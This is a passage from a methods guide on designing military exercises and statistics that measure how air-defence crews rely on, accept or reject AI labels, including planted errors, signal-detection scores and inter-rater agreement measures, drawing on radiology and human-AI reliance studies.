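An exercise needs clear cases, ambiguous cases and cases in which the AI output is deliberately wrong. If a crew gets a clear case wrong, it has probably misunderstood the task or the screen. Ambiguous cases can show how training and doctrine affect a crew's interpretation, and the planted errors show whether the crew checks the AI output.

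Organisers should set a rule for what counts as ambiguous before any crew takes part. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* describes a test with 130 hard scans, 40 easier scans that showed a stroke and 80 scans that showed no stroke. The researchers defined "hard" by the size and location of the damage and the time since symptoms began. They also chose the scans so that the software was about as accurate on them as on the full collection. An air-defence exercise might define hard tracks by range, speed and the number of sensors that detected them.

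Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, show how to plant errors in AI recommendations. They tested 35 hospital staff on the treatment of injured children, using a simulated AI system so that they could control its mistakes. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out 28 past patients whose need for treatment was borderline. Two doctors then judged separately whether each patient had needed blood, and the researchers dropped four patients on whom the doctors disagreed. Each participant saw 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong. The researchers put the wrong ones on borderline decisions to make them believable. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

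The outputs crews see first affect how they treat a later error. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because the product was fictitious, the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and its figures may not apply to a system they use every day.

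Planted errors can also make a confidence figure false. If the screen shows "72%" on 25 tracks, about seven of those labels should be wrong. If the organiser makes half of them wrong, the crew is using a much worse system than the real one. A crew that ignores the labels will seem to show good judgement in the exercise, but it will show algorithm aversion, or excessive distrust, when it returns to the real system. To help prevent this, organisers should tell the crews afterwards which errors they planted.

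Ground truth is easiest to get for identification. A recorded track may belong to an aircraft that was later identified, and the organisers of a training exercise know which vehicles they placed on the range. Recommended plans rarely have one correct answer. Experts can judge them, but dropping every case on which the experts disagree, as Mastrianni and colleagues did, removes some of the most ambiguous cases, where military units may well differ most. It would be better to keep those cases for comparing units with each other and leave them out of any accuracy score.

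A set of 40 cases might contain 18 clear ones, 12 ambiguous ones and 10 with planted errors. That is harder than most days on duty, and the FDA warns that a set enriched with difficult cases will probably change how readers perform. Crews that accept a third of the wrong labels in the exercise may therefore not accept the same share at sea. The FDA also advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them, which is sound advice for measuring whether the software helps overall. An exercise about responses to AI errors has to choose cases that way, so it cannot also measure how much the system helps.

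### Answers before and after the AI output

If a crew sees the software's label before answering, organisers cannot tell whether the crew followed it or would have reached the same answer alone. The usual solution is to ask the crew for an answer, then show the output and let the crew revise. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this method with West Point cadets.

Each answer should separate what the crew believes from what its rules of engagement let it do. Having each member write down a private answer before the crew talks also helps. On the Vincennes, a record of the final decision alone would not have shown where the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending began.

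Asking crews to answer before they see the AI output changes the behaviour that organisers want to observe. In research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people who had to give an answer before seeing AI advice were less likely to accept it, whether the advice was right or wrong. Time pressure seems to increase reliance on whatever comes first, since hurried people stayed closer to the machine's prediction when they saw it at the start, and closer to their own answer when they had already given one. Patriot and Aegis crews normally see a labelled track from the beginning, so a crew that answers first may look more independent in the exercise than it is on duty. Organisers can check for this by asking for an answer first in half of the cases and showing the label immediately in the other half.

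Comparing the two answers can also lead to a statistical mistake. A crew that does badly on its first pass through the cases, partly by bad luck, will probably do better on the second whatever the AI output says, so weak crews will seem to benefit most from AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found this false pattern in data on 140 radiologists. Unaided skill and the benefit of AI appeared strongly linked when measured on the same scans, but the link was no longer statistically significant when separate scans were used for each. To test whether weaker crews rely on the software more, an exercise should likewise measure the crews' skill on one set of cases and their response to AI on another.

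### Crews without AI, case order and repeats

Crews differ even without AI. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists working unaided caught between 20% and 93% of real abnormalities. Suppose that army crews fire on 60% of tracks that carry an AI label and navy crews fire on 40%. If they fire on 58% and 38% without the label, the gap is 20 points either way, and the AI explains little of it.

A crew's first answer is not enough to show what it would have decided without AI, because people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first attempt. Some also change their minds because they get a second look. A group without AI should therefore see the same cases on the same screen, without the AI output, and get the same chance to revise. With few crews available, it is more efficient to have every crew judge half of the cases with AI and half without, and to swap the halves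 between crews so that each case is judged both with and without AI.

Randomizing the case order keeps fatigue and practice from always affecting the same cases. Randomizing matters more when some outputs are wrong, because a crew that catches an error on case 3 may distrust the next ten labels. But if every crew gets its own random order, a difference between two services might come from the order. One solution is to draw four random orders and give each to one crew from every service. The information within each case always arrives in the same sequence.

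Crews must have no contact with each other until the last one has finished. If they all work at the same time, separate rooms and collected phones are enough. If they take turns over several weeks, earlier crews will tell later ones about cases such as an airliner that looks like a fighter. Organisers can hold back a few cases for the later crews, then compare how those crews do on the new cases and on the ones that may have leaked.

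Finally, some cases should appear twice to show how consistently each crew answers. If two crews disagree on 20% of cases, but each also changes its own answer on 20% of the repeated cases, the disagreement may come only from inconsistency, not from differences in training or doctrine. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same scan so that doctors do not remember it. Few exercises last that long, so organisers have to disguise the repeats, for example by rotating the map and changing the track numbers and place names while keeping distances, speeds and the AI output the same.

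### Material that some allies cannot see

When a coalition exercise depends on intelligence that some allies may not see, deleting it from their version alone makes the inputs differ.

Deleting a secret intercept from everyone's version works only if the organisers also rerun the AI system without it. Otherwise the intercept could still raise a label's confidence to 91% with nothing on the screen to justify it, and the figure could even reveal that the intercept exists.

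Invented material avoids the problem, and it has become easier to produce. Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a two-person team used AI to help rewrite more than 2,000 pages of material for Operation Sluss-Tiller, the final exercise of the US Army's civil affairs course. They treat AI text as a draft that a person must approve. The drawback of fiction here is that forces differ partly in what they know about real opponents, and crews cannot use that knowledge against an invented one.

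If the restricted source is too important to leave out, the organisers can measure its effect. Four American crews could see the full version, while four other American crews and four allied crews see the releasable version. Comparing the American and allied crews who saw the releasable version is fair because they had the same information. Comparing the two American groups shows how much the restricted source changes decisions. If it moves them by 30 points, the allies' caution on real operations may come more from not having the source than from their attitude.

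### How many crews

Twelve crews judging the same 40 cases give 480 judgments, but these carry less information than 480 independent judgments would. Judgments by the same crew resemble each other, because a cautious crew is cautious on most cases. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all the variation in judgments that comes from lasting differences between crews.

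When judgments are correlated, the average of several is less precise than it would be if they were independent. Its variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases per crew and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. With 40 cases and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. For estimating an average, such as how often crews accept a wrong label, the 480 judgments give as much information as 480 / 4.9, or about 98, independent ones. If the true rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if all 480 were treated as independent.

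Adding cases hardly helps, while adding crews helps a lot:

| Crews | Cases per crew | Judgments | Design effect | Worth in independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 4.9 | 98 |
| 12 | 80 | 960 | 8.9 | 108 |
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 2.9 | 166 |
| 24 | 40 | 960 | 4.9 | 196 |

With 12 crews, the last column cannot exceed 120, the number of crews divided by the correlation, however many cases are added. This is awkward for organisers because adding a case takes an afternoon's preparation, while adding a crew means taking it off duty. Counting people instead of crews does not raise the limit, because the 60 people in 12 crews of five still make only 12 sets of joint decisions.

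Comparing services is harder still. If the 12 crews are split evenly among three services, each service has four crews, whose 160 judgments provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. Two services would have to differ by roughly 24 percentage points before the organisers could be fairly confident that the gap was not due to chance. An exercise of this size could detect a service that accepts nearly everything the software proposes, but it would miss most subtler differences.

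The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small trial run should replace it with an estimate. The formula also ignores variation from the choice of cases. All the crews judge the same 40 cases, so one strange case affects every crew, and the results may not hold for other cases. The FDA asks for margins of error that account for variation in both readers and cases. Adding cases is worthwhile when comparing two particular crews rather than the services they come from. The design effect also matters less when comparing a crew's own decisions with and without AI, because the crew's general caution affects both sets of decisions and largely cancels out.

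### Multi-reader studies in radiology

Radiology has a well-developed version of this design. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, many doctors read the same scans with and without AI, and researchers compare the results with the known diagnosis. The FDA describes this kind of study as the typical way to test detection software with its users.

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran a large study, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, with 61 readers from 17 countries and scans of 360 men. The ground truth came from biopsies, surgery or at least three years of follow-up. The researchers randomly divided the scans and readers into six groups, so that eight to 11 readers read each set of 60 scans. Each reader read half of the set with AI and half without, waited four weeks, and then read all 60 again in a new order with the conditions swapped.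 A military exercise could divide its cases in the same way, as long as every service had crews in every group.

With AI, the readers caught 96.8% of significant cancers instead of 94.3%, and correctly cleared 50.1% of men without significant cancer instead of 46.7%. Each reader assessed each scan once with AI and once without, and a third of the assessments changed between the two readings. Some of those changes would probably have happened even without AI. If the readers had also assessed a few scans twice under the same condition, it would have been possible to estimate how many.

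Within each group, the readers had the same scans and AI scores, which is close to what a same-input exercise requires. But they were individual doctors rather than crews, and the study compared experts with non-experts rather than one country with another.

The lesson about crew numbers also applies when comparing crews by experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without AI but only seven with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 unremarkable with and without it. However, each group's 30 readings came from three doctors. If readings by the same doctor had a correlation of 0.1, the 30 would be worth about 16 independent readings. In a study of 140 radiologists, Yu and colleagues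 found that years of experience did not reliably predict who benefited from AI, although Twilt and colleagues found larger gains among non-experts. Organisers should not assume that their senior crews will be better at catching the planted errors.

### Fixed cases inside a free-running exercise

Many officers will object that a crew working through 40 recorded cases in a quiet room is taking an exam rather than taking part in an exercise. Its decisions have no consequences, the enemy does not react, and no one is tired or frightened. Corson and Kuemmerlein complain that rigid methods already push military exercises towards "scripted theater", and they want AI to make scenarios respond to what trainees do. Twilt and colleagues raise a similar concern in radiology, listing their online workstation as a limitation because it may have differed considerably from what radiologists use at work.

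The objection is right about what recorded cases leave out, but in a fully reactive exercise, as in a war game, the staffs soon face different situations, so their decisions can no longer be compared fairly. Live use of AI has a similar problem. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. These were decisions about real patients, but the radiologists read different scans, so part of the gap may come from the patients.

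A mixed design combines free play with fixed injects, which are prepared pieces of information or events that controllers feed to the participants. Exercises already schedule injects on a master scenario events list, so organisers can add a dozen fixed ones at set times, each with its recorded AI output. At 10:00 on the second day, for instance, every crew sees the same unidentified track approach from a direction that the crew's earlier actions could not have affected. Controllers hold back other events for ten minutes and record the crew's answers before and after the AI's label appears. The track then turns away, whatever the crew decided, and free play resumes.

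The injects have to make sense however the battle has gone. Corson and Kuemmerlein use a language model to look for conflicts between events, asking it, for example, whether an assassination on day 3 would cancel any meetings on day 4. The recorded output must also look exactly like the live output around it, or crews will learn to spot the test.

This design needs fewer cases, but that loses less information than one might expect. Twelve crews judging 12 injects each give 144 judgments, equivalent to about 69 independent ones if the correlation is still 0.1, compared with 98 for the full set of 40 injects. The greater loss is in variety, because only three or four of the 12 injects can contain planted errors.

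Crews will also reach each inject in different states. One that lost a ship an hour earlier may fire sooner than one that has had a quiet morning, and the organisers could mistake that for a difference in doctrine. To check, they can give every crew a matching set of cases in a quiet room before the exercise begins. If two services differ both there and under pressure, events during the exercise are unlikely to be the cause. If they differ only under pressure, the organisers need to look at what happened to each crew before the inject.

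Neither format shows how trust changes over months of use. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. A crew that has just received a system may therefore treat it differently a year later. Organisers who keep their recorded cases secret can give them to the next year's crews and compare the answers.

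## Measuring how well each unit relies on the AI

Suppose two units identify the same 100 radar tracks, and the AI labels each track "hostile" or "not hostile". The AI is right on 80 of them. Unit A accepts 78 of the 80 correct labels and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Unit B accepts 68 of the correct labels and 2 of the wrong ones. There are only two possible labels, so a unit that rejects a wrong one gets the track right. Both units are therefore right on 86 tracks (78 + 8 for Unit A and 68 + 18 for Unit B), but Unit A accepted six times as many of the AI's mistakes.

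Accepting a label here means identifying the track as the AI did, whether or not the crew is allowed to fire.

### The four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a crew can follow it or reject it, so there are four outcomes:

| Outcome | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 78 | 68 |
| Rejected correct advice | 2 | 12 |
| Followed wrong advice | 12 | 2 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 8 | 18 |

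In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues classed cadets' decisions to follow wrong AI advice as automation bias and decisions to reject correct advice as algorithm aversion. They acknowledge that "algorithm aversion" may not fit the motive, since a cadet who keeps a first answer may simply be sure of it.

The denominator for each outcome should be the number of chances a crew had to produce it. Unit A followed wrong advice on 12 of the 20 tracks where the AI was wrong, or 60%. Dividing by all 100 tracks gives 12%, a figure that would fall if the AI made fewer errors, even if the crew was just as likely to follow wrong advice. In real data, the West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the trials counted, but the estimate was 8.3% when Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants.

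### Why the first answer matters

Suppose Unit A had also recorded its own answer to each track before seeing the label:

| AI label | Crew already agreed | Crew disagreed, then switched | Crew disagreed and kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (80 tracks) | 60 | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong (20 tracks) | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The crew and the AI agreed from the start on 68 tracks, so the crew's final answer would be the same whether it followed the label or ignored it. Only the other 32 tracks show how much the crew relied on the AI. Unit A accepted 12 wrong labels, but eight matched mistakes the crew had already made, so the AI caused only four of the errors. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

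Not all researchers follow this rule. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found competing ways of scoring reliance. If a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, one common method counts the case as over-reliance, while another leaves it out because the person never had to choose between two answers.

The West Point results seem to include such cases. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets each judged five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 44% of them, which makes roughly 520 trials with AI advice. The study reports 516, so its count seems to include trials on which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, the study recorded some cadets who were right all along as rejecting correct advice.

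### Switching and relative reliance

The switching rate is the share of cases in which a unit changes its first answer after seeing the advice. Unit A changed 22 answers, which is 22% of all tracks but 69% of the 32 on which it disagreed with the AI. Studies use both denominators, so a switching rate means little unless the organisers say which one they used.

How often people agree with an AI is a poorer measure of reliance than how often they switch to its answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 online participants make predictions before and after seeing AI advice. In the group that used a single AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend, 80% of final answers matched the AI's, but most of that agreement existed before participants saw the advice. When the AI contradicted them, they switched only 33% of the time.

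Two further measures separate useful switching from harmful switching:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a unit switches to the AI's answer when its own first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Unit A did this on 18 of 20 tracks, or 90%.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a unit keeps its first answer when that answer was right and the AI was wrong. Unit A did this on 8 of 12 tracks, or 67%.

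Organisers need both measures, because a crew that always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance. In Tsuchiya and Baba's single-AI groups, people predicting reoffending scored 36% for AI reliance and 73% for self-reliance. A separate group predicting incomes scored 59% and 49%, although the advice was 70% accurate in both tasks. Even a well-measured score may therefore not carry over from identifying aircraft to planning resupply.

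When the AI's output is a quantity, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a unit moves from its first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a logistics staff first asks for 200 truckloads, the AI recommends 300 and the staff settles on 250, the weight is 0.5. Complete plans rarely have one correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that such outputs may need other measures.

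All these measures score a decision by its outcome, so a crew can score poorly for reasonably following a label that is usually right but was wrong that time. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They separate the shortfall caused by relying on the AI too often or too rarely from the shortfall caused by relying on it in the wrong cases.

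Suppose the screen held enough evidence to settle every disagreement between Unit A and the AI. An ideal crew would then have followed the AI on 20 of the 32 disputed tracks and got all 32 right. Unit A followed it on 22, which made 30 the best possible score, and got 26. Two of its errors came from following the AI too often and four from following it on the wrong tracks. In its other eight errors, Unit A made the same mistake as the AI.

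### Signal detection

A crew that becomes more trusting will usually accept more correct labels and more wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using the theory to study how people catch faulty AI outputs.

The theory assumes that each label strikes the crew as more or less believable. Correct labels are more believable on average, but some wrong ones look convincing too, so the two groups overlap. The believability of each group follows a bell curve, and the crew accepts every label above some threshold. If *H* is the share of correct advice that a unit accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice it accepts, then:

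*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 10% becomes −1.28. The value *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two curves, and it is zero for a crew that accepts correct and wrong labels equally often. The value *c* is the position of the threshold. It is negative for a crew that accepts advice readily and positive for a reluctant one.

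| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | 78/80 = 97.5% | 68/80 = 85% |
| *F* | 12/20 = 60% | 2/20 = 10% |
| *z*(*H*) | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| *z*(*F*) | 0.25 | −1.28 |
| *d′* | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| *c* | −1.11 | 0.12 |

Unit B is better at telling good labels from bad, while Unit A accepts nearly everything. Accuracy hides both differences.

These figures use all 100 tracks, which is the only option if the crews never gave a first answer. Counting only the 32 tracks on which Unit A first disagreed with the AI lowers *H* to 90% and *F* to 33%. Unit A's *d′* is still about 1.71, but its *c* moves from −1.11 to −0.43, so more than half of its apparent bias toward accepting advice came from tracks on which it already agreed with the AI.

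### Which threshold is best

No single value of *c* is right for every unit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), by researchers who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, gives a formula for the best threshold, based on how often the AI is wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs. The paper scores people on catching errors. Rewritten for accepting advice, the formula is:

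best *c* = ln(*β*) / *d′*

Here *β* is the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from accepting a wrong label to the harm from rejecting a correct one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, *β* is 20/80, or 0.25. The best *c* is then −0.81 for Unit A and −0.60 for Unit B, so Unit A accepts labels too readily and Unit B not readily enough.

Unit B has much more room to improve than Unit A. Even with the best threshold for accepting labels, Unit A would get only about 86 or 87 tracks right, because it cannot tell correct labels from wrong ones well enough. Unit B would get about 91. However, Unit B's current caution would be ideal if accepting a wrong label did about five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, as it might near a civil air route.

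Real people often do much worse than either crew. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept advice at all. In four of the datasets, though, the researchers had to infer how often people accepted advice by comparing separate groups with and without AI.

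An overall score can also rise without any improvement in *d′*. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that people had become better at telling correct advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

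### Small numbers of planted errors

If a crew accepts none of the wrong labels, *F* is zero and *z*(*F*) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. A crew that accepts none of ten wrong labels then has an *F* of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

The correction also makes *d′* depend on how many wrong labels a crew saw. A crew that accepts none of three wrong labels gets an *F* of 12.5%, and its *d′* is about 0.54 lower than that of a crew that accepts none of ten, even if they treat correct labels identically. Organisers should therefore compare *d′* only between units that had the same number of wrong labels, and apply the correction to all of them. Chance also affects *d′*. If Unit B had accepted three wrong labels instead of two, its *d′* would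 have dropped from 2.32 to 2.07.

### The same accuracy with different thresholds

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a difference of this kind in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI help. Three groups received an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the AI's evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

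The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or *d′*. But all three groups that received recommendations had a *c* 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group without AI, so they needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. The group that saw evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher *d′*, but their knowledge made no difference to *c*.

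In this study, a "hit" meant detecting a theme, not accepting correct advice. The equivalent measure for an air-defence crew is how readily it calls a track hostile. Organisers can calculate this and how readily the crew accepts the AI's labels from the same records. The two might differ, as a crew could be cautious about the AI's labels yet quick to see threats.

The shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias may not have been harmful. The group without AI had a *c* of about 1.16, so it was very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If themes were present about half the time, the recommendations moved people closer to the best threshold. The study found no difference in accuracy, but it may have missed one because each participant judged only 20 sets of words. It does show that organisers who compare only accuracy can miss a change in how people decide.

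### Time and requests for more information

In the same experiment, people who received a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who had to explore the evidence took 48.5 seconds, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A fast crew is therefore not necessarily careless, and a crew facing a missile may have to decide quickly. Comparing a crew's times on correct and wrong labels is more informative. If the crew takes longer on the wrong ones, it has probably noticed a problem, even if it accepts them in the end.

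Organisers can also log every source a crew opens and every request it makes for another sensor. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) treats such checking as separate from trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a choice. Many requests may reflect diligence or indecision. If the requests are concentrated on labels the AI got wrong, that suggests the crew knows when to check. Checking every label equally may take too long in a real attack.

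Some crews will hold fire and ask for a second look instead of accepting or rejecting a label. The study of socially fluent AI reported "not sure" answers separately and left them out of *d′*, while Berger and colleagues counted uncertain diagnoses in the colonoscopy data as errors. Leaving these answers out inflates the score of a crew that avoids every hard case, and counting them as errors lowers the score of a crew that was right to wait. Organisers should report how often each crew deferred, and on which labels, alongside its other scores.

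### Stated confidence and calibration

A crew can also state its confidence before and after it sees the label. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, confidence rose after the advice in most groups. Whether such a rise is justified depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual results.

Agreement with the AI is a good reason for a crew to be more confident, but not certain, because people and machines sometimes make the same mistake. Unit A was right on 72 of its 100 first answers, and on 60 of the 68 tracks (88%) where the AI agreed with it.

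The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number. For each track, it is the squared difference between the crew's stated probability that the track is hostile and the actual outcome, counted as 1 if the track is hostile and 0 if it is not. A crew that says 90% scores 0.01 if the track is hostile and 0.81 if it is not. The crew's overall score is the average across all tracks, and lower is better.

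The AI's confidence figures affect how well any crew can do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that people may decide better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. If every label reads "72%", the number doesn't help a crew find the mistakes. The software may then be the cause of a low *d′*, but not of a difference in *d′* between two crews given the same output.

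### What trust questionnaires miss

Asking crews how far they trust the system is much easier than planting errors and recording first answers, but their replies are a poor guide to behaviour. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Overall, people who trusted it more agreed with it more. Within each of the three groups that the researchers examined separately, people who trusted it more agreed with it less, although in one group this could have been chance. A survey that pooled several military services could similarly misrepresent the relationship within each service.

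Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether they felt pressure from the AI and whether it seemed more intelligent than they were. Of 18 correlations between those answers and switching, only three were statistically significant. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they doubted AI's competence yet relied on it heavily. Kahn and colleagues likewise found that cadets and civilians had nearly equal average trust scores but followed wrong advice at different rates.

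People may also have no way of knowing whether an AI deserves their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Organisers who reveal the answers during an exercise will therefore measure how fast crews learn, not how they behave on an ordinary day, when they may not find out for weeks whether a label was right.

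Asking a crew how many of the 100 labels it thinks were wrong is more useful than asking whether it trusts the system, because organisers can check the answer. If a crew says five when the true number is 20, it overestimates the software's reliability, and showing it the software's record may help. If Unit A says 20, it knows how often the software is wrong but still accepted 12 of the 20 errors, so it needs practice in spotting them.

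## Measuring how far units disagree

Units A and B each got 86 of the 100 tracks right, but not always the same ones. A table of their decisions shows how often they treated a label the same way:

| | Unit B accepts | Unit B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit A accepts** | 66 | 24 |
| **Unit A rejects** | 4 | 6 |

Both accepted 66 labels and both rejected 6, so their raw agreement is 72%.

### Cohen's kappa

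Two units that accept most labels will often agree by luck. Unit A accepts 90% of labels and Unit B accepts 70%. If they accepted labels at those rates without looking at the tracks, both would accept 63% of them (0.9 × 0.7) and both would reject 3% (0.1 × 0.3), which makes a chance agreement of 66%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the units used:

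*κ* = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often label kappa values with words, but Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A kappa of 0.18 is "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on two others.

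Part of the disagreement comes from Unit A's greater willingness to accept labels. It accepted 20 more than Unit B, so the two could have agreed on at most 80 tracks, and their highest possible kappa was 0.41. Unit A accepted 24 of the 28 labels on which they differed. If the units were equally willing to accept labels, the probability of a split this uneven would be below one in 1,000 by McNemar's test.

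### When nearly every case gets the same answer

Kappa can be very low for units that rarely disagree. Kowalska and colleagues show this with two vets who examined 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. For the left eyes, the vets gave the same verdict on 53 dogs, or 88%, but their kappa was only 0.18, the same as for Units A and B. Since the vets passed nearly every dog, chance would have produced 86% agreement. The researchers then altered the data to give 27 agreed passes and 26 agreed failures, keeping the seven disagreements. Chance agreement fell to 50% and kappa rose to 0.77.

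An exercise made up mostly of clear cases would have the same problem, because nearly every crew would accept nearly every label. Organisers therefore cannot compare this year's kappa with last year's if the mix of cases has changed. If two crews both accept every label, kappa is undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. This happened to two pairs of reviewers in *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management* (2026), who agreed to exclude every article in their batches.

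It helps to report agreement on each answer separately. The vets' agreement was 94% on passes but only 22% on failures, so they rarely failed the same dogs. Some researchers use the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is twice the raw agreement minus 1, or 0.44 for Units A and B. Others use Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates and would be 0.59 for the same units. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0 for a personality disorder but an AC1 of 0.86. Because the same table can give 0.18, 0.44 or 0.59, organisers should choose their coefficient before they see the data and print the table beside the result.

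Organisers also have to decide whether to compare the units' decisions to "accept" or "reject" the software's label, or their resulting judgements of "hostile" or "not hostile". Units A and B agreed on 72 tracks either way, because both saw the same label on each track. But kappa can differ, because chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. If half of the labels in each cell of the table read "hostile", each unit would call 50 tracks hostile, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be 0.44 instead of 0.18. The lower figure describes how similarly the units treat the software, and the higher one how similarly they classify the tracks.

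### More than two units, and missing answers

With several units, organisers can use Fleiss' kappa. For each track, they calculate the share of all pairs of units that agree. If four of five units accept a label and one rejects it, 6 of the 10 pairs agree. The average of these shares over all the tracks is the raw agreement. Chance agreement is based on how often all the units together gave each answer, so for two units the result can differ slightly from Cohen's kappa. For Units A and B, Fleiss' kappa is 0.13.

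Fleiss' kappa requires an answer from every unit on every track, and in an exercise some crews will run out of time or lose their connection. Krippendorff's alpha can use any track that at least two units answered. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) compared alpha and Fleiss' kappa on simulated data. With complete data, they were practically identical. With half of the answers deleted at random, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value in all three scenarios tested, while Fleiss' kappa, which had to drop every incomplete case, was off by more than 20%. Crews, however, probably won't skip tracks at random. If they run out of time mainly on the hard ones, the remaining tracks will make the crews look more alike than they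 are, whichever measure the organisers use.

Alpha can also take account of the order of the answers. If one crew accepts a label, alpha can count a crew that rejects it as further away than a crew that asks for a second look. Fleiss' kappa does not use that order, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) points out, so it treats any two different answers as equally far apart.

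### Noise audits

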